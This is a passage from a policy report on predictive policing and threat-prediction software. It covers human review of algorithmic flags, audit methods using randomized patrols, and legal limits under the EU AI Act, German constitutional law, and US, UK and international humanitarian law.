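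Officers still gave the conflicting advice an average rating of nearly five out of seven, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only advice that confirms their views. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether officers were right to doubt the advice. It does suggest that officers are least likely to catch errors that match their expectations, which is a serious weakness if the software learned from records created by officers like them.

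Preliminary results from Colombia show how reviewers can undo a correction. In *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) gave police captains the number of reported crimes in two imaginary neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents report in each, then asked which neighbourhood had more crime. An earlier version, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), reports a sample of 182 captains.

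A neighbourhood with 30 reports and a reporting rate of 60 per cent had about 50 crimes, while one with 24 reports and a rate of 30 per cent had about 80. The captains were right 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime. When they had to correct for the reporting rate, as in this example, they were right only 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

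Some captains also received advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates. Those who had been neglecting the rates often overrode this advice when it contradicted their own judgement, and were more likely to follow an algorithm that made the same mistake. So if a police force corrected its crime map for under-reporting, as Akpinar and colleagues tried to do for Bogotá, its commanders might still send patrols to the same places as before. Captains whose latest job involved analysing crime reports were more likely to look at the reporting rates, which suggests that relevant experience helps.

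British evidence may come from an experiment on AI-assisted risk assessment that the College of Policing is advertising to people who have worked in law enforcement or intelligence. The target is at least 120 responses, about 24 per condition, so the experiment will probably detect only large effects.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence suggests they can't, and that the policies then do harm by making faulty tools look safe. The agency can say that a person made the decision, and the vendor can say that its product only gave advice. A front-line officer may take the blame for an error that neither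 of them fixed.

Green would require an agency, before using a tool, to justify it publicly and produce evidence that the proposed human review works. If the agency could not fix a faulty tool, it would have to stop using it.

Green's claim about people's abilities seems too broad. Staff who check matches for air passengers in Germany reject more than half of them, so some kinds of review remove many errors. But those staff can often compare a name and date of birth with a police record. An officer reviewing a prediction that someone will commit a burglary next year has nothing comparable to check. Green's argument is strongest for predictions of that kind, but his demand for evidence is reasonable for both kinds of review.

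### What a reviewer needs

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, Palantir software that compiles files on people it may deport and maps where they might live, with a confidence score for each address. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a deportation officer's testimony about ELITE in an Oregon court case. The officer compared ELITE to Google Maps and said that a raid under review came from an "ELITE lead", but he did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

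His testimony does not prove that the score was wrong. But without knowing its source, he could not tell a recent address from one that the person had left years ago, or judge whether a second database was independent of the first. To do better, a reviewer needs:

- **Independent evidence.** An officer could watch the address or speak to someone who knows the person.
- **Time.** A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.
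- **Authority to refuse.** A reviewer who expects an override to damage his career will probably accept the software's advice.
- **The error rate.** Someone who knows that nine in ten flags are wrong will look for different evidence from someone who believes that nine in ten are right.

Official rules can remove that authority altogether. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that officers could treat a match from a facial recognition app as definitive and ignore a birth certificate. If so, agency policy allows officers to disregard better evidence than the app's match.

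Even ideal reviewers can correct only the cases they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the software shows them only the people it has flagged, they can clear false alarms but won't find the attackers it missed.

### What an audit should measure

An audit looks at the results of many decisions, so it can find errors that no reviewer would notice in a single case. A useful one makes these comparisons:

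| Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Precision and recall | Flags and actual outcomes, at the threshold in use |
| Errors by group | Wrong flags and missed cases among different races, ages or neighbourhoods |
| Gain over a simple rule | The software and last year's map or a short checklist, with the same number of flags |
| Drift | This quarter's results and earlier ones |
| Effect of the action | Outcomes with and without the patrol or visit |

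Published tests often leave out the figures an agency needs. The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial tools in one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. But the AUC averages over every possible threshold, and an agency uses only one or two. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that very few studies report calibration.

Police records alone cannot supply all of this, because patrols affect both crime and what gets recorded. Assigning patrols by lottery can provide much of the missing information. Suppose the software flags 40 squares of a town each week, and the force randomly chooses 20 of them for extra patrols. Over a year, each group has 1,040 weekly forecasts. Burglaries occur in 78 of the cases without extra patrols and 52 of the cases with them.

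The unpatrolled squares show that the forecast's precision was 7.5 per cent. The gap between the two halves suggests that patrols prevented burglaries in about 26 cases, with a likely range of 4 to 48. The same draw tests the forecast and the patrols separately. The auditor would also check neighbouring squares in case the burglars had moved.

For offences that officers discover themselves, the force must also patrol some unflagged squares at random. Suppose patrols discover drug offences on 8 per cent of visits to flagged squares and 4 per cent of visits to the other 1,160. One visit to every square would then produce about 3 discoveries in the flagged squares and 46 elsewhere, so the flagged squares would contain only about 6 per cent of the offences that patrols could find. Without the random visits, nearly all the recorded offences would come from flagged squares, and the software would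 seem to have predicted where almost all offences occur.

A force cannot search random people in the same way. If a support programme has too few places, the force can choose by lot among people with similar scores and compare outcomes for those who get a place and those who don't. Simulations before deployment can reveal a possible feedback loop, but they cannot replace these tests because they rely on assumptions about how officers and residents will behave.

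Audits can change what police do. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study the force had commissioned found that the technology performed significantly differently for Black people. Facial recognition looks for known people instead of forecasting crime, but the example shows why it is useful to measure errors by group and be willing to act on the results.

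### Los Angeles, Santa Cruz and Kent

In March 2019 the inspector general who oversees the Los Angeles police published a review of the department's data-driven programmes, including PredPol and Operation LASER. Operation LASER gave people points for things such as gang membership, violent offences and contacts with officers, and listed high scorers as "chronic offenders". The inspector general found that police divisions chose people for the list inconsistently. Weaknesses in the data prevented the review from establishing whether the programmes had reduced crime.

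The department had already suspended the list in 2018, and it ended the rest of LASER a month after the review. It dropped PredPol a year later, citing the cost. Santa Cruz's police chief suspended PredPol in 2017, and the city council passed a ban in 2020 after concerns about racial bias.

Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018, after about five years. This is the most instructive of the three withdrawals because Kent had hosted the silent test in which the formula clearly beat human analysts. A senior officer said the software had a good record of predicting where crime would happen, but it was harder to show that the force had used the predictions to reduce crime.

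These decisions show that police can use such software for years without collecting the data needed to defend it, but they don't prove that the forecasts were inaccurate. If Kent had patrolled a random half of the flagged boxes from the start, it might have known after a year or two whether to renew the contract.

### Britain's algorithm register

Outsiders can ask for an audit only if they know a system exists. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a public register in which government bodies explain how and why they use algorithmic tools. It is compulsory for central government departments but not for police forces. As of 2025, the register had only two police records, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries*. The College of Policing is examining around 100 deployed tools, so the register probably covers very few of them.

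PoliceAI has promised a separate register of the AI that forces use. Its value will depend on whether forces must contribute and what they have to disclose. Residents would learn little from a product name and an assurance that "a human makes the final decision", and much more from the flagging threshold, the latest precision and recall, the action that follows a flag and the date of the last audit.

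### A workshop on police AI

A register informs people about tools that police have already chosen. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries*, published in August 2026, tested a way to involve people earlier. The researchers brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day. Small mixed groups rated 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk, with particular attention to racial bias.

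All three groups that rated crime hotspot maps called them a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. They objected to using arrest data and to treating more arrests as the goal, but not to planning patrols. All four groups that rated individual reoffending scores called them unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself, and participants suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend. Three groups rated scores for likely victims a medium risk, and two rated them unacceptable.

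The distinction matches much of the evidence on forecasting, since a map can rely on victims' reports and a mistaken patrol usually does less harm than a mistaken judgement about a person. But the ratings don't measure public opinion, because most of the community representatives already worked with the police on race, so people who reject such cooperation were missing. The researchers say that citing their work as support for adopting a technology would be a misuse of it. The workshop's more useful result is that people without technical training asked good questions about whether a tool works and who benefits. Police already used some of the tools, such as live facial recognition, but a force could ask the same questions before it buys a new one.

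### Secrecy and confidential inspection

Agencies argue that disclosure helps offenders. This argument can justify keeping tonight's patrol map secret, as with the Border Patrol's search patterns, but it can't justify withholding last year's error rates. An agency can also publish its maps after a delay.

Some checks require the secret details. An agency could let an independent inspector with security clearance examine the code, data and individual cases in private. The inspector should choose which cases to examine, because an agency that chose them could leave out its worst mistakes. The inspector could publish the error rates and say whether the agency had fixed earlier problems, without revealing how to avoid detection. The public would still have to trust the inspector, so someone other than the agency should appoint them.

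Companies may also refuse to reveal how their products work. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes trade secrecy as a central obstacle to accountability and proposes impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. More simply, a police force can refuse to buy software that its auditors cannot inspect. It must also keep the records, because even a cleared inspector could not have tested Bristol's models after the code went missing.

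### When to switch a system off

An agency should decide what would make it stop before it starts, while it has no results to explain away and less money at stake. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who must justify an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. For a threat-prediction system, reasonable grounds for switching it off would be:

- At the threshold in use, it does no better than a simple map or checklist in two audits in a row.
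- A trial large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit finds none.
- The expected harm to people it wrongly flags is greater than the expected benefit of acting on its correct flags.
- One group bears much more of the harm from its errors, and the agency cannot correct or justify the difference.
- Reviewers miss most of the errors that auditors plant, and more time or training does not help.
- The agency cannot produce the code, data or outcomes that an auditor needs.

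The last of these should lead to an immediate pause, because an agency without those records cannot tell whether any of the other conditions apply. For a tool that guides protection, such as Spain's risk ratings for women who report violence, the agency also needs a replacement ready. Otherwise, switching off a poor rating system could leave women with no assessment.

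## When the law allows action on a prediction

An agency may act on a prediction only if the law permits the action, however accurate the agency's software is. The main question is how much evidence the state needs about a particular person before it acts against someone who may have done nothing. Most legal systems require almost none for a patrol and a great deal for detention. But legislators and judges developed these rules for officers' observations and informants' tips, which are different kinds of evidence from a risk score.

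### Innocence and group statistics

Strictly, the presumption of innocence means that prosecutors must prove guilt at a criminal trial. That rule has little bearing on patrols or home visits, since neither is a way of convicting someone. Critics of prediction rely on a broader principle, that the state should judge people by what they have done rather than by what similar people tend to do.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example of the problem with group statistics. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. A spectator chosen at random has a 50.1 per cent chance of having sneaked in. Civil courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities, yet few people think the organisers should win a case against him on that figure alone, because it would be the same if he had paid. Testimony from a witness who saw him climb the fence is better evidence, since she would probably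 not have reported it if he had used the gate.

A score built from a man's age, address and friends' arrests has the same weakness, because it would be just as high if he did not intend to hurt anyone. He can also do little to lower it.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied that all evidence relies on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness partly because witnesses with a clear view are usually right. That is true, but the witness's account still depends on what the person accused actually did. A useful test is whether the evidence would probably have been different if the person were harmless, which is clearly true of a recent threat to kill a neighbour but not of a postcode.

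### Hunches and the duty to protect

Supporters of prediction point out that police hunches are also predictions, and often bad ones. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge found that the city's police had made 4.4 million stops in eight and a half years, and that only 1.5 per cent of frisks found a weapon. She ruled that the police had made unconstitutional stops. Goel, Rao and Shroff later modelled stops for suspected weapons and estimated that police could have found most of the weapons by making only 6 per cent of the stops.

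This is good evidence that statistics can improve on hunches. But the model's most useful information was what officers had seen at the time, such as a suspicious bulge in someone's clothing. The study therefore supports using statistics to check individual evidence more than it supports scores from old records.

European states also have a duty to prevent some crimes. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that police must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), it required the authorities to assess the risk when they learn of domestic violence. A police force that ignored a strong warning could therefore break the law. The US Supreme Court has not recognised such a general duty. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), it rejected a claim by a mother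 whose husband killed their three daughters after police failed to enforce a restraining order.

The duty to protect is a strong reason to assess danger, but it does not justify every response. Police can often protect a threatened woman by guarding her or finding her a refuge, which requires less evidence against her husband than locking him up. Few scores identify both the victim and the immediate risk that *Osman* requires.

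### The EU's ban on some personal scores

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies and agencies from supplying or using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

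The word "solely" could make the ban easy to avoid, since a police force could add one trivial fact to a profile. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, try to prevent this by requiring any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they give useful examples:

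- Software that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would probably break the ban.
- So would a tool that scores children partly on the risk scores of their siblings and friends, and leads police to register and monitor them.
- Police who already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery, because they discussed buying guns in dark-web chat groups, may use AI to combine crime maps with records of the suspects' cars.

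The Commission accepts risk scores for prisoners seeking early release and for defendants awaiting trial, because a conviction or a current charge connects them to a crime. It does not make clear whether police may use a three-year-old arrest to score someone's risk of committing a burglary. If they may, the ban would not cover many of the scores that police want, including some like Chicago's.

The ban also covers only predictions that someone will *commit* a crime. It doesn't cover scores that predict who is likely to be a victim, even though Chicago's police used a list of likely victims to look for suspects.

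Most place-based forecasts are also outside the ban, because they do not assess an individual. The exception is software that profiles a person using their neighbourhood's risk score, which the Commission treats as person-based. The ban does not cover predictions about companies or minor administrative offences, or AI used exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* criticises the Commission's guidelines for not explaining where law enforcement ends and national security begins. The boundary matters most for terrorism, which can fall under both, although a system that serves both purposes must comply with the Act.

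### High-risk duties from December 2027

Many individual scores that the ban does not cover will count as *high-risk* AI. Their users will have to assign trained people who know about automation bias, understand the system's limits and have the authority to stop it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Until then, a police force in the EU can use a lawful individual score without these safeguards, though data protection and police law still apply.

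The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives examples of law enforcement systems that are not high-risk, including burglary forecasts that do not identify anyone, number plate readers, and cameras that detect unusual movements. It does warn that police could use plate data to reconstruct someone's travels. Scores for likely victims of domestic violence are high-risk, as are tools that classify people as potential extremists from their online posts. The Future of Privacy Forum's conclusion that a system which does not meet all the conditions for the ban will be high-risk is therefore too broad, at least on the Commission's current interpretation.

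A risk score can be legal and still be inaccurate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines cite OxRec, a Dutch tool for predicting reoffending, when describing the opportunities such systems offer. Dutch probation staff used it about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, and the justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it.

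The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement. That could mean that agencies are complying or that nobody is checking.

### Germany's limits on searching the data

Germany's Constitutional Court has set limits on an earlier step, the analysis of police data. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police connect their databases and search them for links between people. Hesse's police did this thousands of times a year with software from Palantir, while Hamburg had not yet used its powers.

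The Court held that such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police process, even if no officer ever contacts them. It accepted that preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim and that the software can find signs of danger that officers would otherwise miss. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains how the evidence required depends on the intrusion:

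| What the analysis can do | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Produce extensive new information about people | An identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty |
| Produce more limited information | An identifiable danger of a fairly serious crime, or a lower threshold if life or liberty is at stake |
| Speed up what officers could find by hand, or identify only dangerous places | It may be enough to respect the purpose for which police collected the data |

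An *identifiable danger* need not be imminent, but specific facts must point to it. A statistical anomaly in a database would not normally be enough.

Both laws failed because they allowed almost any data and any method, including self-learning systems, without requiring an identifiable danger. The Court was also concerned that software could mark innocent people as suspects merely because their data had entered police files. Its requirement of specific facts before a search is a sensible answer to the false alarm problem, because it raises the base rate in the group that police examine.

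The Court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. According to *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026), the ruling prompted a wave of new legislation, and opponents have already filed constitutional complaints against two of the new laws. *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz, 2026) argues that legislators could make these searches much less intrusive by limiting which records they cover, but have made little use of this option. A law could, for example, exclude the records of victims and witnesses.

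The federal government wants similar powers for its own police and for criminal investigators. Its bill for the Federal Criminal Police Office, published by the Bundestag, cites the threat from terrorism and the growing volume of data in investigations. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) objects that a related bill on criminal investigations sets the thresholds too low and does not require a judge's approval. Rohrbach (2026) adds in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the federal plans leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. The Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned on 20 October 2026.

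### Can an algorithm's flag justify a stop in the United States?

American police may briefly stop a person if they have *reasonable suspicion*, which means specific facts suggesting involvement in a crime. An arrest requires *probable cause*, a higher standard. The Supreme Court has not set a percentage for these standards, so the precision a vendor advertises cannot by itself satisfy either one.

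The Court has not decided whether an algorithm's flag is enough to justify a stop. Its closest rulings concern profiles of drug couriers. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980) it rejected a stop that relied mainly on traits shared by many innocent travellers, such as having little luggage. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989) it upheld the stop of a man who had paid $2,100 in cash for plane tickets, flown from Honolulu to Miami for only 48 hours, and travelled under a name that did not match his phone listing. The Court held that these facts counted as evidence whether or not they also appeared in a profile.

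By that reasoning, a court should look at the facts behind a flag and at how many innocent people share them. A software flag on a car would not be enough by itself. An officer may act on another agency's alert without knowing its basis, but the agency that issued it must have had reasonable suspicion.

A crime map can also make a stop easier to justify. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough for a stop but can count alongside behaviour such as running from police. If a forecast labels a street as high-crime partly because of earlier patrols, everyone on that street may lose some protection against being stopped.

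Police often avoid the question by using a traffic offence as a pretext. *Whren v. United States* (1996) permits this, though choosing drivers by race still violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The main limit is *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), which bars police from prolonging a traffic stop to investigate something else without reasonable suspicion. A long search like Alek Schott's therefore needs a justification beyond the traffic offence.

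### Hidden suspicion and local bans

A driver can challenge an algorithm's flag only if she learns about it. *Parallel construction* can keep the flag from her, because it means giving a court a separate, lawful-looking explanation for an investigation while hiding how it really began. Laperruque describes a Chicago police training presentation that told officers not to let facial recognition software become "exculpatory evidence", or evidence that helps the defence. Officers seem rarely to disclose such flags, though he also cites one who told a woman on a road trip in September 2025 that her driving pattern had looked suspicious.

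Some courts and states have required more disclosure. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant information about the facial recognition software that had led police to him, including its error rates. A 2019 Idaho law lets defendants see the data and calculations behind their pretrial risk scores, and bars developers from using trade secrecy to block access. Neither the ruling nor the law helps a driver whom police release after finding nothing.

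American courts usually remedy an illegal search by excluding the evidence from trial, which does not help an innocent person who is never tried. That person can sue local officers, but they often have immunity. Suing a federal agent is harder still, since the Supreme Court rejected a constitutional damages claim against a Border Patrol agent in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022).

Courts may eventually restrict the data collection instead. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025) describes its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, over 176 number plate readers, which it says track drivers without a warrant. A court upheld the city's system, and the residents in the case announced an appeal in January 2026. Senator Ed Markey has written to the border agency asking it to stop using plate readers with predictive algorithms, but his request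 is not binding.

Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020, and New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within a year. A city's ban binds its own police but not federal agencies working on the same streets. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would stop companies from using trade secrecy to keep defendants from examining software used against them. It would help people facing trial more than people on a patrol list. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but Congress did not pass it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

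### Britain's general laws

Britain has no specific ban on predictive policing, so general laws limit it. In England and Wales, police normally need reasonable grounds to search someone in the street. The official code of practice forbids them to rely on stereotypes about groups or on the mere fact that a person has a previous conviction. A high risk score based mainly on such information should therefore not justify a search.

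But section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 creates an exception. If a senior officer reasonably believes that serious violence may happen in an area, they can authorise officers there, usually for up to 24 hours, to search people for weapons without suspecting them individually. A place-based forecast could help to support that belief, so an inaccurate one could lead to searches of hundreds of people whom the software never scored.

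Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, police needed specific legal authority to make a significant decision about someone without human involvement. The Act allows such decisions more generally, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as race or health. The person affected should learn of the decision and be able to contest it. Police can withhold these safeguards where they would harm an investigation, provided that a human reconsiders the decision soon afterwards. Most threat predictions fall outside these rules because an officer makes the final decision, but that depends on the officer's involvement being meaningful, and a quick click of approval should not count. The Act also ended the duty to log why an officer consulted a record, which will make misuse harder to detect.

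The Equality Act 2010 may be more useful to critics because it requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had broken this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's wish to keep its data secret as an excuse. The same reasoning should apply to a crime forecast, though the duty requires police to investigate unequal effects, not necessarily to eliminate them.

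In June 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed a ban on predictive policing as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The House of Commons passed the bill without it.

### Verifying a target in war

The law of war lets an army attack enemy fighters because of their role, even if they are asleep and have committed no crime. Group membership can therefore be a lawful reason to kill someone, even though it is a poor reason to arrest them, so it is essential to define the group correctly. A police officer or civil defence worker is not a fighter just because a Hamas-run government employs them.

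Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to distinguish civilians from military targets, and Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Under Article 57, those planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, take precautions to limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept the core duties to distinguish and to avoid excessive harm as customary law.

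The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* applies these rules to Lavender. It argues that a 20-second check, mainly of whether the target is male, can never satisfy the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, and that a statistical score cannot replace the human judgement needed to weigh civilian harm. The argument is convincing if the check was the only verification, since being male is almost no evidence that someone is a fighter. It would be weaker if other analysts had already verified the target independently, as the Israeli military said its rules required.

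What counts as "feasible" depends on urgency, so soldiers under fire may check less than planners choosing a building days ahead. For a planned strike, it will usually be feasible to compare an old database entry with recent imagery.

### The same prediction, five actions

The table compares the main rules. It simplifies them, and national laws contain many exceptions.

| Action | Evidence required | Notice to the person | Remedy |
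|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | None about any individual | None | Very little, except a discrimination claim |
| Visit | None to knock; usually consent, a warrant or an emergency to enter | The visit, but rarely the score behind it | A complaint or lawsuit |
| Stop | Usually reasonable suspicion or a traffic offence; none for a section 60 search | English officers must give grounds for a search; American officers may give a pretext | A complaint or lawsuit, or exclusion of evidence at trial |
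| Detention | Probable cause for a US arrest; in Europe, facts pointing to a specific offence | Reasons and, if detention continues, a court hearing | Release and sometimes compensation |
| Strike | Feasible checks that the target is military | A warning to civilians if circumstances permit | Almost none in practice |

A court may require much more than a high score to justify detaining someone purely to prevent a crime. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police could hold football supporters for several hours to prevent a fight. The police had evidence that a specific fight was planned, including its likely time and place, and evidence of the men's part in it. A forecast that someone has a 17 per cent chance of violence within 18 months contains none of these details.

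The safeguards generally increase with the harm, except in the last row. A person an army is about to attack gets no hearing, and survivors can seldom obtain the evidence behind the decision or bring a successful claim. Armies can't hold a hearing before every attack, but that doesn't mean they couldn't investigate more attacks afterwards.

### Actions that no rule clearly covers

Repeated police visits can do serious harm even if no single visit is illegal. An officer may knock on a door much as any other visitor may, and most laws do not specify how many visits amount to an intrusion that police need evidence to justify. The Pasco County settlement resolved this question for one sheriff's office but did not create a national rule.

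Existing rules also don't fully settle when a chatbot company may report a user to the police. The US Constitution's limits on searches generally do not apply to a private company acting on its own initiative. Under the Commission's guidelines, the EU's ban can cover companies that act for the police or have a legal duty to predict crimes, but not those that assess customers in the ordinary course of business to protect their own interests. A company that screens chats to protect strangers from violence does not clearly fit either description. The police still need legal grounds for any action they take, but the user may have no right to learn of the report or correct it.

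Discrimination law leaves another gap. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most such laws protect characteristics like skin colour, but software can sort people into new groups that match none of them. One such group might be drivers who make short trips on back roads. If this driving pattern does not closely follow race or another protected characteristic, the drivers may have no discrimination claim, even if police repeatedly stop them and find nothing.

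Police can also use a place-based prediction to act against a person without changing the software. The AI Act treats a program as person-based if it adds a neighbourhood's score to a man's profile. But if an officer looks at a crime map and then stops the same man partly because of where he is standing, the program is still place-based, and neither the ban nor the planned high-risk duties apply to it. The man's protection then depends on ordinary stop-and-search law and on whether the officer mentions the map.
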